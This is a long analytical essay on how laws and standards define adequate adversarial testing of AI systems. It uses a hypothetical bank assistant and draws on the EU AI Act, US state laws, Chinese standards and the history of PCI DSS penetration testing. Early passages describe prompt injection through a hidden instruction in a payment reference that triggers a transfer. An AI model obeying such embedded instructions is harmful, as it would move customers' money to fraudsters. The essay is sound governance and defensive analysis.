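# What Counts as Adequate Adversarial Testing When the Law Sets No Threshold

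## What adversarial testing is and what it means to set no threshold

Adversarial testing means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find and fix its weaknesses. The idea is older than computing. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to that choice of colour. The US National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to probe classified computer systems. The practice spread quickly among AI companies after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and lawmakers took an interest soon afterwards.

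Several laws and codes now require AI developers to attack their own systems, but most do not state how much testing is enough or what result is acceptable. An early example, a US presidential order of October 2023, defined red-teaming as, in essence, an organised search for an AI system's weak points. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, listed the questions this definition left open: which flaws to look for, who should take part and with what resources, how to document and manage the findings, and whether red-teaming would suffice on its own. The US government has since rescinded the order, but later rules leave the same gaps.

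### A bank assistant as the running example

Suppose a mid-sized European bank adds a customer service assistant to its app. The assistant runs on a general-purpose language model that the bank buys from an AI company. Customers log in and type requests in ordinary language. The assistant can answer questions, look up the customer's accounts and past transactions, and transfer up to 1,000 euros at a time without staff approval.

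The hypothetical bank's assistant could read out a stranger's balance. It could also send money to a fraudster who had hidden an instruction in the reference line of an incoming payment, a trick known as prompt injection.

In a single week of October 2026, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all ruled out letting outside AI agents move customers' money, though JPMorgan and Schwab were building their own tools, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A few months earlier, Pape's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (2026) reported two industry leaders' view that banks' fraud and identity controls were not designed for software that acts as the customer.

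### Four terms that buyers and sellers confuse

A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known weaknesses that does not try to exploit them. At the bank, a program would list the servers behind the assistant that run outdated software. Scans are cheap and worth running, but a scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the system is secure. Security Magazine's *Making Sense of Security Testing* notes that scanners miss subtle weaknesses that a person with some intuition would spot, and that real attackers may combine several flaws of low or medium severity.

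A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in. Here the tester, usually a person, tries to reach the customer database through one of those outdated servers. One definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *penetration testing* comes from a testing guide (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008). It says that evaluators mimic real attacks and mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one would. The glossary's *Vulnerability Scanning* entry, from the same guide, covers only identifying machines and the weaknesses associated with them.

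In red teaming, people or programs play the part of an attacker with a goal. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to simulated attacks on financial firms, distinguishes this from penetration testing. A penetration test examines technical and configuration weaknesses, often in one isolated system, whereas a red team targets the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. A red team at the bank might pose as a fraud ring, opening an account, sending payments with hidden instructions, phoning the call centre, and seeing whether anybody notices.

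Adversarial testing is the broadest of the four terms because it also covers attacks that involve no break-in. For example, a tester might log in as an ordinary customer and try to get the assistant to reveal a neighbour's balance. In AI law, "red teaming" and "adversarial testing" are mostly interchangeable.

Practitioners are less settled. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. According to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), participants generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods, but admitted that no best practices exist for it. The article also notes that people often confuse red-teaming with elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do.

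Majumdar and colleagues have a different complaint. They argue that AI companies have narrowed red teaming to finding flaws in the model, when its original purpose was to question the whole plan, starting with whether it needs AI at all. At the bank, for example, attacking only the language model cannot reveal that the transfer tool fails to check who owns an account, because that tool is outside the model.

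### Who does what

The AI company that trained the model is the developer. The bank is the deployer, which puts the model to use and adds the instructions and tools. A tester attacks the system, and may work for either company or come from outside. An auditor checks whether the tests took place as described and whether the results support the conclusions, but does not attack the system. Standards bodies such as NIST write technical guidance on testing, which is usually voluntary until a law or contract makes it binding. The regulator enforces the legal duty and can ask to see the records.

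The developer cannot test a transfer tool that the bank has not yet built, and the bank usually cannot see how the developer trained the model. If the law requires only one of them to test, the required testing will not cover the whole assistant.

### Six things a testing rule can fix or leave open

A rule that requires testing can set the scope, the method, the amount of effort, who tests, what happens to the findings, and the pass mark (a stated result that the system must reach). It can also leave any of these to the company. Feffer and colleagues cover many of the same topics in a bank of questions for people who plan red-teaming exercises.

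The six are independent of one another. The TIBER-EU framework, which European authorities use to oversee test attacks on the live systems of banks and other important firms, shows how much a rule can specify about the other five without setting a pass mark.

| What a rule can fix | The question for the bank assistant | What TIBER-EU requires |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only the language model, or also the transfer tool, the login and the call centre? | Critical or important functions, with the people, processes and live systems behind them |
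| Method | A fixed list of attacks, or attackers who adapt? | Scenarios based on intelligence about real attackers, with no warning to the firm's defenders |
| Amount of effort | How many attempts, over how many days, and how often? | A full project in set phases, normally every three years |
| Who tests | Bank staff, the developer or an outsider? | Specialists who meet deliberately stringent requirements, under the eye of the authority's own team |
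| What happens to findings | Who fixes them, who retests, and who sees the report? | A remediation plan, a summary report and an attestation |
| Pass mark | How many successful attacks are too many? | None |

The last row is deliberate. The ECB states that the test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'", so a firm can do badly and still comply fully. According to the ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* page, there is no pass or fail because the test is meant to help the firm learn its strengths and weaknesses and improve. The reporting guidance, the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025), still prescribes what the summary must contain: the reasons for including or excluding each function, the attack paths the testers carried out, the targets they did and did not reach, any departures from the plan, and what the defenders detected.

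The reverse, a rule that sets a pass mark but leaves everything else open, would be close to worthless. Suppose the rule allows no successful attacks, and one attack in a thousand succeeds against the assistant. A tester who sends a hundred independent attacks will see no failures about nine times in ten, and the bank will pass. A result of zero failures therefore means little unless we know how thorough the testing was. CSET notes more generally that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

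The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That figure helps decide which developers must test their models, but it doesn't set a pass mark for the tests.

### Why lawmakers leave the pass mark out

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". These limits apply to estimated risk, and engineers can work with them because they have models of how the parts fail and, in many cases, long records of failures. Koessler and colleagues point out that for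 the most advanced AI systems, there is little data from past incidents and a poor understanding of why the systems fail.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a speed limit, with broad principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date faster, and writing a good one requires knowing what adequate behaviour looks like. Schuett and colleagues conclude that red-teaming requirements should stay abstract for now, because the science is young and developers know best how to draw out their own models' capabilities. Under their proposal, a law might name the kinds of capability to test, require the involvement of independent third parties and tie the results to release decisions, but not prescribe the tests in detail.

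AI systems also differ too much for a single number to fit them all. Andrew Eichen, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that regulators have turned to red teaming because quantitative standards are hard to apply to generative systems. His reasons are that the systems' outputs shift with small changes in the prompt and that companies build the same model into very different products.

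The attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce a failure, would not work as a common number, though it is the obvious candidate. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) uses a banking chatbot to show why. The rate varies from one session to the next and depends on whether the attacks relate to banking, so comparing two applications by their rates alone can mislead. A two per cent rate might be tolerable for rude replies but would be disastrous for unauthorised transfers.

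Another concern is that companies will aim for the number instead of the purpose behind it. Schuett and colleagues point to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. An AI developer could manipulate its results more simply, by training the model on the test's known attacks or choosing a lenient grader (the person, rule or program that decides whether an answer counts as a failure). Koessler and colleagues expect the same pressure on risk estimates, which are uncertain enough for a company to arrive at the figure it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility".

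These are good reasons not to set a number, but much weaker reasons to leave everything else open. Schuett and colleagues assume throughout that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They recommend broad principles only together with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and an urgent effort to build up regulators' expertise. A legislature that adopts the abstract duty without the oversight has adopted only the easier part of the proposal.

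### What the omission costs

The most obvious drawback of setting no threshold is that the bank cannot know beforehand whether its testing will satisfy the regulator. The regulator must judge every case on its own facts, which is slow and expensive and can lead to different decisions for similar firms. Schuett and colleagues expect cautious companies to do more than the principle requires and bold ones to do less.

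A company that has not committed to a limit can also talk itself into accepting whatever risk the test reveals. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main arguments for thresholds, because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight and a limit fixed in advance prevents this. They concede that companies would then be tempted to skew the measurement instead. That is still some progress, since an outsider can repeat a measurement more easily than work out what a management board would have thought intolerable before it saw the results.

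The third problem is that companies are pushed toward the cheapest test. If a two-hour scan and a three-week red team exercise both produce a document headed "adversarial testing report", and either satisfies the rule, the bank's purchasing department has little reason to pay for three weeks. Something like this has happened in ordinary computer security. In its blog post *Penetration Testing*, NetSPI, which sells such tests and so has an interest in the matter, complains that competitors use the name for work that doesn't include penetrating anything.

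The evidence in AI is thinner but points the same way. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found no common standard for reporting them. Some testers with limited time repeatedly tested for the kind of harm that was easiest to provoke and did not test for other risks. They conclude that offering red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries "verges on security theater".

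A pass mark would not solve that last problem and could easily make it worse, because the weakest test finds the fewest failures and so earns the best score. Strict requirements for scope, method, effort, testers and findings guard against weak tests, and TIBER-EU concentrates on these. A pass mark has the narrower purpose of binding the company before it knows the result, and the law does not have to set it. Feffer and colleagues include the level of risk the organisers will accept among the questions to answer before an exercise begins. The bank could write down today that a single transfer to an account the customer did not choose will stop the launch.

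## What the laws fix and what they leave open

The European and American AI laws relevant to adversarial testing mostly apply to the companies that build the models. The bank in the example buys its model, so these laws largely don't cover it, although it depends on the testing they require. China's rules apply to whoever offers the service to the public, and they include numerical requirements.

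### The EU duty on the most advanced models

Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, to evaluate them. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include documented adversarial testing aimed at identifying and mitigating systemic risks. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name.

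The duty covers only the model, so it does not reach the bank's transfer tool. It is also limited to systemic risks, which the Act defines as risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale from one product to the next. A customer who talks the assistant into revealing a neighbour's balance has found a real flaw but hardly a systemic risk, so the developer could comply fully without ever testing for it.

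The method is hard to specify because there is no official standard to follow. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It directs providers to the EU Code of Practice, which is far more detailed than the Act but does not carry this presumption. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission assesses whether they are adequate.

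Article 55 does not specify how much testing is required, whether in hours, number of attempts or the interval between tests. The only guidance on who should test is in the preamble. The European Commission's text of *Recital 114* calls for evaluation, particularly before a model first goes on the market, and for "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own, so a developer may use only its own staff if it can defend that choice.

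The rules on documentation are firmer. Under *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, the technical file must describe the evaluation strategies and results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying limitations. A separate point covers the measures for internal or external adversarial testing "where applicable", which is odd because the testing is compulsory. That point concerns how the provider organised the testing and does not expressly mention the findings. But Article 55 makes adversarial testing part of model evaluation, so the findings most naturally belong with the evaluation results, and a provider that recorded only the set-up would risk non-compliance.

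### The EU duty on high-risk systems

A different part of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The bank's assistant probably isn't high-risk as long as it only answers questions and moves money. If the bank let it assess who is creditworthy, the assistant would become high-risk and the bank would become its provider.

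The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance, but the security measures need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The article gives no figures and does not mention testing. It only has the Commission encourage the development of benchmarks.

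In the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the risk management rules require the provider to test the system before putting it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The provider must therefore set a pass mark, but it chooses the value. A bank that provides a credit assistant might decide that no more than one manipulated application in 10,000 may change a lending decision. A rival could choose one in 100. A regulator who objected would have no figure to cite and would have to show that the rival's choice was inappropriate for a system that decides on loans.

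Even so, a provider that sets its own pass mark is committed to it before knowing the result. Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions for use to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity the system was tested against, so business customers can compare lax standards with strict ones.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

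Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The Omnibus also added a second way to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as compliant with that part if it meets the act's relevant conditions.

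If the bank did build the credit assistant, one amendment would require the bank and the model's supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the bank needs to comply. The bank could use that agreement to obtain the access its testers require.

### California and New York

The American state laws hold developers to promises they write themselves. California's SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their main duties on companies that have annual revenue above 500 million dollars and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

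Both laws concern catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the listed kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or expert-level help with a biological weapon. A few stolen transfers at one bank would fall far short of this definition.

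The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, reviews the results before release and uses third parties. The section does not mention adversarial testing, red teaming or any other particular kind of test. Its "thresholds" are levels of capability, defined by the developer, at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They are not pass marks, since a model that reaches one may need more safeguards.

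The law has force because developers must comply with their own frameworks. A developer whose framework promises three weeks of outside red teaming breaks the law if it stops after two, but one whose framework promises only "rigorous testing" can hardly break it. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. As written, the law seems to let a company with a bad result revise its framework first and explain afterwards, though it would have to explain in public.

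With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It may lawfully report that none did. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier Californian proposals would have required third-party audits.

New York's law moved in the same direction. An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to put in place safeguards against "unreasonable risk of critical harm". When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance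 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The March 2026 amendments brought the act into line with California's rather than answering her complaint by specifying the tests, and neither earlier duty appears among the amended act's transparency requirements.

Small differences remain between the New York and California laws. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while a Californian one need only describe how the developer approaches it. New York's financial regulator also has broad power to make rules under the act. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill from May, would require the regulator's AI office to adopt minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028. Another Senate bill concerns outside verification that developers follow their own frameworks. Neither bill has become law.

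A presidential order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government until it was rescinded in January 2025. The federal tests of models' hacking ability, finalised in August 2026, are voluntary.

### China's numbers

In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory. In practice it has more force than a recommendation, because companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must usually pass a security assessment before they can register the service.

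TC260-003 requires the provider to build three question banks. The main bank must contain at least 2,000 questions and cover 31 listed risks, with at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the others. The second must contain at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the third at least 500 that it should answer, including some on sensitive subjects such as history and religion.

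The assessor runs three checks, one by human reviewers, one by a keyword filter and one by a classification program. Each check uses at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the main bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The assessor also draws at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

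The pair of refusal rates is the cleverest part of the design. The 5 per cent limit rules out a model that refuses everything, which would be safe but useless. The samples are also large enough to give a fairly precise result. If 88 per cent of a model's answers to the whole main bank were acceptable, it would have at most about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 90 per cent in a random sample of 1,000.

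But that precision applies only to a question bank the provider writes itself, and the numbers do not determine how difficult the questions are. The test is also static, meaning the questions are prepared in advance, so a good score is little evidence of resistance to an attacker who rewords a request after each refusal.

The overall pass rate can also hide a complete failure on one risk. Some risks, including violations of personal information rights, need only 20 questions, or one per cent of a 2,000-question set. A model could fail all 20 and lose only about one percentage point. Such a failure would be disastrous for the bank's assistant. A question-and-answer test would also miss the flaw that lets a hidden instruction in a payment reference trigger a transfer.

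Eight of the 31 risks are classed as violations of "core socialist values", so a high pass rate partly measures successful political censorship.

### The four sets of duties compared

| What a rule can fix | EU, most advanced models | EU, high-risk systems | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model and its systemic risks | The system, in its intended use and foreseeable misuse | Catastrophic risks | 31 listed risks, mostly about content |
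| Method | "State of the art" protocols, none named | Metrics the provider defines beforehand | Whatever the developer's framework describes | Random samples from question banks |
| Amount of effort | Open | Open | Open, unless the framework commits to an amount | At least 2,000 questions in the main bank, 1,000 of them sampled |
| Who tests | Insiders or outsiders, "as appropriate" | Mostly the provider, with an outside assessment for some systems | The developer, which must disclose any outside role | The provider or an assessor it hires |
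| What happens to findings | Mitigate the risks and document the testing | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Review before release and publish a summary | An assessment report |
| Pass mark | None | Compulsory, but the provider sets it | None | 90 per cent acceptable answers, and two refusal rates |

### How "state of the art" and "appropriate" acquire a meaning

Where the table has gaps, the laws use words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "state of the art". A regulator applies these words to the facts after the company has acted, and a court may later disagree with the regulator.

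German law has long experience with the most technical of these terms. In a 1978 ruling on the licence for a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three levels of strictness. "Generally accepted rules of technology" are what most practitioners already follow. The "state of the art" is the most advanced stage of technical development, which may be ahead of common practice. The strictest level, the "state of science and technology", requires the precautions that the latest science considers necessary, even if engineers cannot yet provide them. The court accepted such open wording because rigid rules would hold back technical progress and, with it, safety.

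This scheme does not bind EU courts, but it is a sensible guide to Article 55. On this reading, a developer that tests as its competitors do has met only the lowest level. If researchers have published a stronger attack method that capable testers can use, the developer should use it or be able to explain why not. The duty also becomes stricter over time without any change in its wording, so a test plan that was adequate in 2025 may fall short in 2027.

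Cost matters under some of these standards. Article 32 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does apply to the bank because the assistant handles customers' personal data. It requires appropriate security, including regular testing of security measures where appropriate, and lists the state of the art and the cost of implementation among the factors to consider. Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention cost. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes that companies' duties under the Act should depend on how severe and uncertain the risks are, and offers tests for what counts as appropriate and state-of-the-art mitigation.

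The Digital Omnibus explains the word "adequate" unusually clearly. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce fake intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider probably could not demonstrate this without attacking its own system. The explanation applies only to this ban and leaves "sufficiently" undefined, but it makes adequacy depend on results as well as on what other companies do.

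Producing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even in a test. The preamble leaves room for legitimate red teaming only where national law provides a defence.

### Common practice is not a safe defence

American negligence law reached a similar position in a case about tugboats. In March 1928 two tugs, including the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Weather warnings had gone out by radio, but neither tug had a working receiver. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, held the tugs' owners liable even though most tug companies did not supply radios. He accepted that common practice usually amounts to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Some precautions are so important, he added, that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their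 omission."

For AI developers, this means that following common practice is useful evidence of adequate testing but doesn't settle the question. Developers may not even be able to show what common practice is, since Feffer and colleagues found no common standard for reporting red-teaming exercises. The price of the missing precaution also matters. A radio receiver was cheap, and so are automated tools that send thousands of attack prompts. A company that had not run even these would find the omission hard to defend, though running them may not be enough.

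Hand later gave a formula for such judgements in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. If the burden of a precaution is B, the probability of the harm is P and the size of the loss is L, then omitting the precaution is negligent when B < P × L. If the precaution only reduces the probability of the harm, P is the size of that reduction.

Suppose a three-week red team exercise costs the bank 60,000 euros and would cut the chance of a four-million-euro fraud from five per cent to two. The expected saving is 0.03 × 4,000,000 = 120,000 euros, twice the cost, so skipping the exercise looks negligent. If the exercise cut the chance only from five per cent to four, the saving would be 40,000 euros and skipping it would look defensible. Nobody knows these probabilities for a new AI system, so in court each side's expert would give an estimate that favoured their own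 side.

### Why an order to be "reasonable" can fail

Open legal standards work better for judging past conduct than for ordering future conduct. LabMD, a small medical laboratory, learned in 2008 that a file with the personal data of about 9,300 people had been exposed through file-sharing software on an employee's computer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out the order.

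The order, in the court's words, said "precious little about how this is to be accomplished", and the judges imagined what enforcing it would look like. In their example, the FTC returns to court and claims that LabMD has disobeyed the order by leaving out a security measure. The FTC's expert testifies that any reasonable programme includes the measure, and LabMD's expert disagrees. The order does not mention the measure, so the court cannot find that LabMD disobeyed it. If the court sided with the FTC anyway, it would in effect be rewriting the order, and it might have to do so again at every later hearing.

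In *LabMD*, the court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness had been unlawful, and rejected only the FTC's remedy. It did not invalidate the duty of reasonable security, though some readers think it did. The FTC responded with more specific orders that listed safeguards such as staff training, access controls and encryption.

An American regulator that ordered an AI developer to "conduct adequate adversarial testing" would face the same objection. The Californian and New York laws partly avoid it, because a developer's own framework can be as specific as any order. But this works only if the developer chooses to write a specific framework.

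The bank faces the same problem on a smaller scale when it hires a tester. If the contract required only "adequate adversarial testing of the assistant", a judge would have to decide between two experts without a definition to apply. The bank could instead require the tester to spend fifteen working days attacking the assistant, the transfer tool and the login, adapt the attacks to the defences, and retest after every fix. If the tester stopped after ten days, the bank could prove the breach from the timesheet.

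## How penetration testing was defined under the payment card standard

The card industry faced an undefined testing duty twenty years before AI regulators did. Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (December 2004) required businesses that handled card data to carry out annual penetration tests but did not define the term. The industry took two decades to settle on a definition, partly because many companies kept treating an automated scan as a penetration test.

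Card companies enforce the standard, usually called PCI DSS, by contract; it is not a law. A shop has to show its bank that it complies, and the bank has to show the card companies. The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by five card companies including Visa and MasterCard, has maintained the standard since 2006.

PCI DSS covers the cardholder data environment, the Council's term for the people, processes and technology that store, process or transmit card data. If the hypothetical bank's assistant can read out a customer's full card number, the assistant is part of that environment, and the bank must already include it in a penetration test.

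### One sentence in 2004

The original Requirement 11.3 was a single sentence requiring companies to perform penetration testing on their "network infrastructure and applications" at least once a year and after any significant upgrade, such as adding a web server. It set the frequency and a rough scope but didn't specify the method, who should do the testing or what to do about any weaknesses. Requirement 11.2 called for vulnerability scans at least every quarter, and a vendor qualified by the card industry had to run the external ones.

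Some practitioners read the two requirements as if the scans were enough. In August 2007, a contributor to a security mailing list called the standard vague and suggested that a company might never need a penetration test. Wright (2007) replied in *FW*, a post to the same list, that the standard was "far from vague" and quoted Requirement 11.3. Wright was right that the test was compulsory, but the sentence he quoted would not have stopped a company from buying a fifth scan each year and filing it as a penetration test.

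### The 2008 supplement: repeat until clean

In April 2008 the PCI Security Standards Council published a short explanation, *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing*, which distinguished reporting weaknesses from trying to exploit them. The industry still uses this distinction.

The supplement also allowed a company to use its own staff if they were experienced penetration testers and did not report to the managers of the systems being tested. For example, the person who runs the firewall should not test it.

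Under the payment card standard, if the tester gained access, the company should correct the weakness and repeat the test "until the test is clean". This is the closest the standard has come to a pass mark for penetration tests. Like any pass mark, it favours weak testing, because a company that only wanted to finish quickly could hire a poor tester who would find nothing on the first test.

The supplement did little to prevent this. It was only guidance and set no minimum amount of work, and the Council had no reporting requirements for penetration tests. According to *New Penetration Testing Requirements Explained*, published by SecurityMetrics, which sells such tests, the supplement still left a lot of room to interpret what a penetration test was.

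### Version 3.0: a written method and an attack on the boundary

The next major change came in version 3.0 of the standard, in November 2013. In a preview that August, *PCI DSS and PA-DSS* (2013), the PCI Security Standards Council explained that people had asked for more detail on penetration tests and stricter checks on scope. It also listed inconsistent assessments among the general reasons for the new version. E-Commerce Times warned merchants that some penetration testing vendors followed a private method with no basis in any formal standard, and that others might test from outside the network but not from inside.

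The new text, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2013), required every company to have a penetration testing methodology. The methodology had to be based on an accepted approach, such as NIST's testing guide, and cover the whole perimeter of the card environment and its critical systems. Testers had to work from both inside and outside the network and attack both the applications and the machines running them. They also had to consider threats and vulnerabilities from the past 12 months, and the company had to keep the test results.

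A written method gives an assessor something to compare the test with. If the method includes an attack from inside the network and the report describes only attacks from the internet, the assessor can see the gap without being an expert hacker.

Version 3.0 also replaced the idea of a clean test with a more modest requirement that the company correct the exploitable weaknesses the tester found and test again to confirm each correction. An assessor can check this by matching every weakness in the report to a fix and a retest.

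Version 3.0 added a requirement to test segmentation, the separation of card systems from the rest of a company's network. A retailer that puts its tills on a separate network can leave most of its other computers outside the standard. This saves a great deal of money, so companies are tempted to rely on separation that doesn't work. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Council Publishes Guidance on Penetration Testing* (2015), attackers often got in through networks that companies had considered out of scope. Under the new requirement, a company that relied on segmentation had to have testers attack it at least once a year and after any change to it.

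The new penetration testing rules closed a loophole. A company could still exclude systems from the test, but testers also had to try to disprove its reason for excluding them. The rules became compulsory in the middle of 2015.

### The 2015 guidance: running a tool is not enough

Seven years after the first supplement, the PCI Security Standards Council found that the difference between a scan and a penetration test "still causes confusion within the industry". Its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) therefore compares the two. A scan typically takes seconds or minutes per machine and relies mainly on automated tools. A penetration test may last days or weeks and is essentially manual, though the tester may use tools.

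The Council stated that "simply running an automated tool does not satisfy the penetration testing requirement". It added that a report that only lists vulnerabilities does not meet the intent of the test. These statements rule out the common practice of presenting a scanner's output as a penetration test report.

The definition requires a human tester because a tool cannot judge what a weakness means in a particular company. A tester who gets into one server can use it to attack the next.

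Some of the guidance's practical advice suits an AI system with hardly any change:

- The company should give the tester information about the system in advance. A tester who starts with no knowledge spends paid time finding out what the company could have handed over.
- Where many customers share a system, the tester should receive an ordinary customer's login and try to reach other customers' data. This is exactly the test the bank needs for its assistant.
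- Protective filters should not interfere with the test, because the aim is to learn whether the service would survive if the filters failed. The bank could have testers attack the assistant with its input filter switched off, and then again with the filter on.
- A flaw in one place may come from a habit that produced similar flaws elsewhere, so the company should look for those too.

Under the guidance, the company and the tester should also agree on "success criteria" before the test. These define how far the tester may go and when the test is complete, not whether the company passes. One possible criterion is that the tester has seen restricted data without the expected access controls, so meeting it reveals a weakness in the company's security.

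### Version 4.0: closing the next loophole

Version 4.0, published in 2022, moved the penetration testing rules from Requirement 11.3 to 11.4. The previous version remained valid until 31 March 2024, according to Tenable's *PCI DSS v4.0 Overview* (2024). A limited revision, version 4.0.1, followed in June 2024.

The required contents of a methodology stayed nearly the same. Version 4.0.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) adds a documented approach to assessing and addressing the risk from whatever the testers find. It also requires companies to keep the results for at least 12 months, whereas version 3.0 set no period.

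The bigger change is in the explanations printed beside the rules. The Council explains that a scan alone is not a penetration test, and that a penetration test is inadequate if it only tries to exploit the weaknesses a scan found. Without the second point, a seller could run a scanner, try to exploit the weaknesses it listed, and truthfully claim to have attempted exploitation. The stated objective of the requirement now refers to attacks by "a competent manual attacker".

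Version 4.0 also requires providers that host several customers to support those customers' external penetration tests, according to Penetrify (2026), another seller of tests. Without this rule, a shop could be required to test its systems while its hosting provider refused permission. The bank could end up in the same position with the supplier of its language model, unless their contract gives the bank's testers access.

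### Why only the scan has a pass mark

The rules for the external scan were simpler than those for the penetration test, which came to cover method, scope, tester and retesting. Holloway and Bloomfield, two of the Council's staff, describe the scan as "pass/fail" in their slides for companies, *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*. To pass, a company must fix every vulnerability that scores above 3.9 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Some flaws also cause an automatic failure.

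The Council also states that nobody can pass or fail a penetration test. It calls the exercise "not truly a 'test'" and says the best outcome is a list of weaknesses for the company to address.

| What a rule can fix | External vulnerability scan | Penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Systems that face the internet | The whole perimeter of the card environment, its critical systems and any segmentation |
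| Method | An automated search for known weaknesses | A documented methodology based on an accepted approach |
| Amount of effort | At least every three months and after significant changes | At least every 12 months and after significant changes, with no minimum number of hours |
| Who tests | A vendor approved by the Council for the quarterly scans | A qualified insider or outsider who is independent of the people running the systems |
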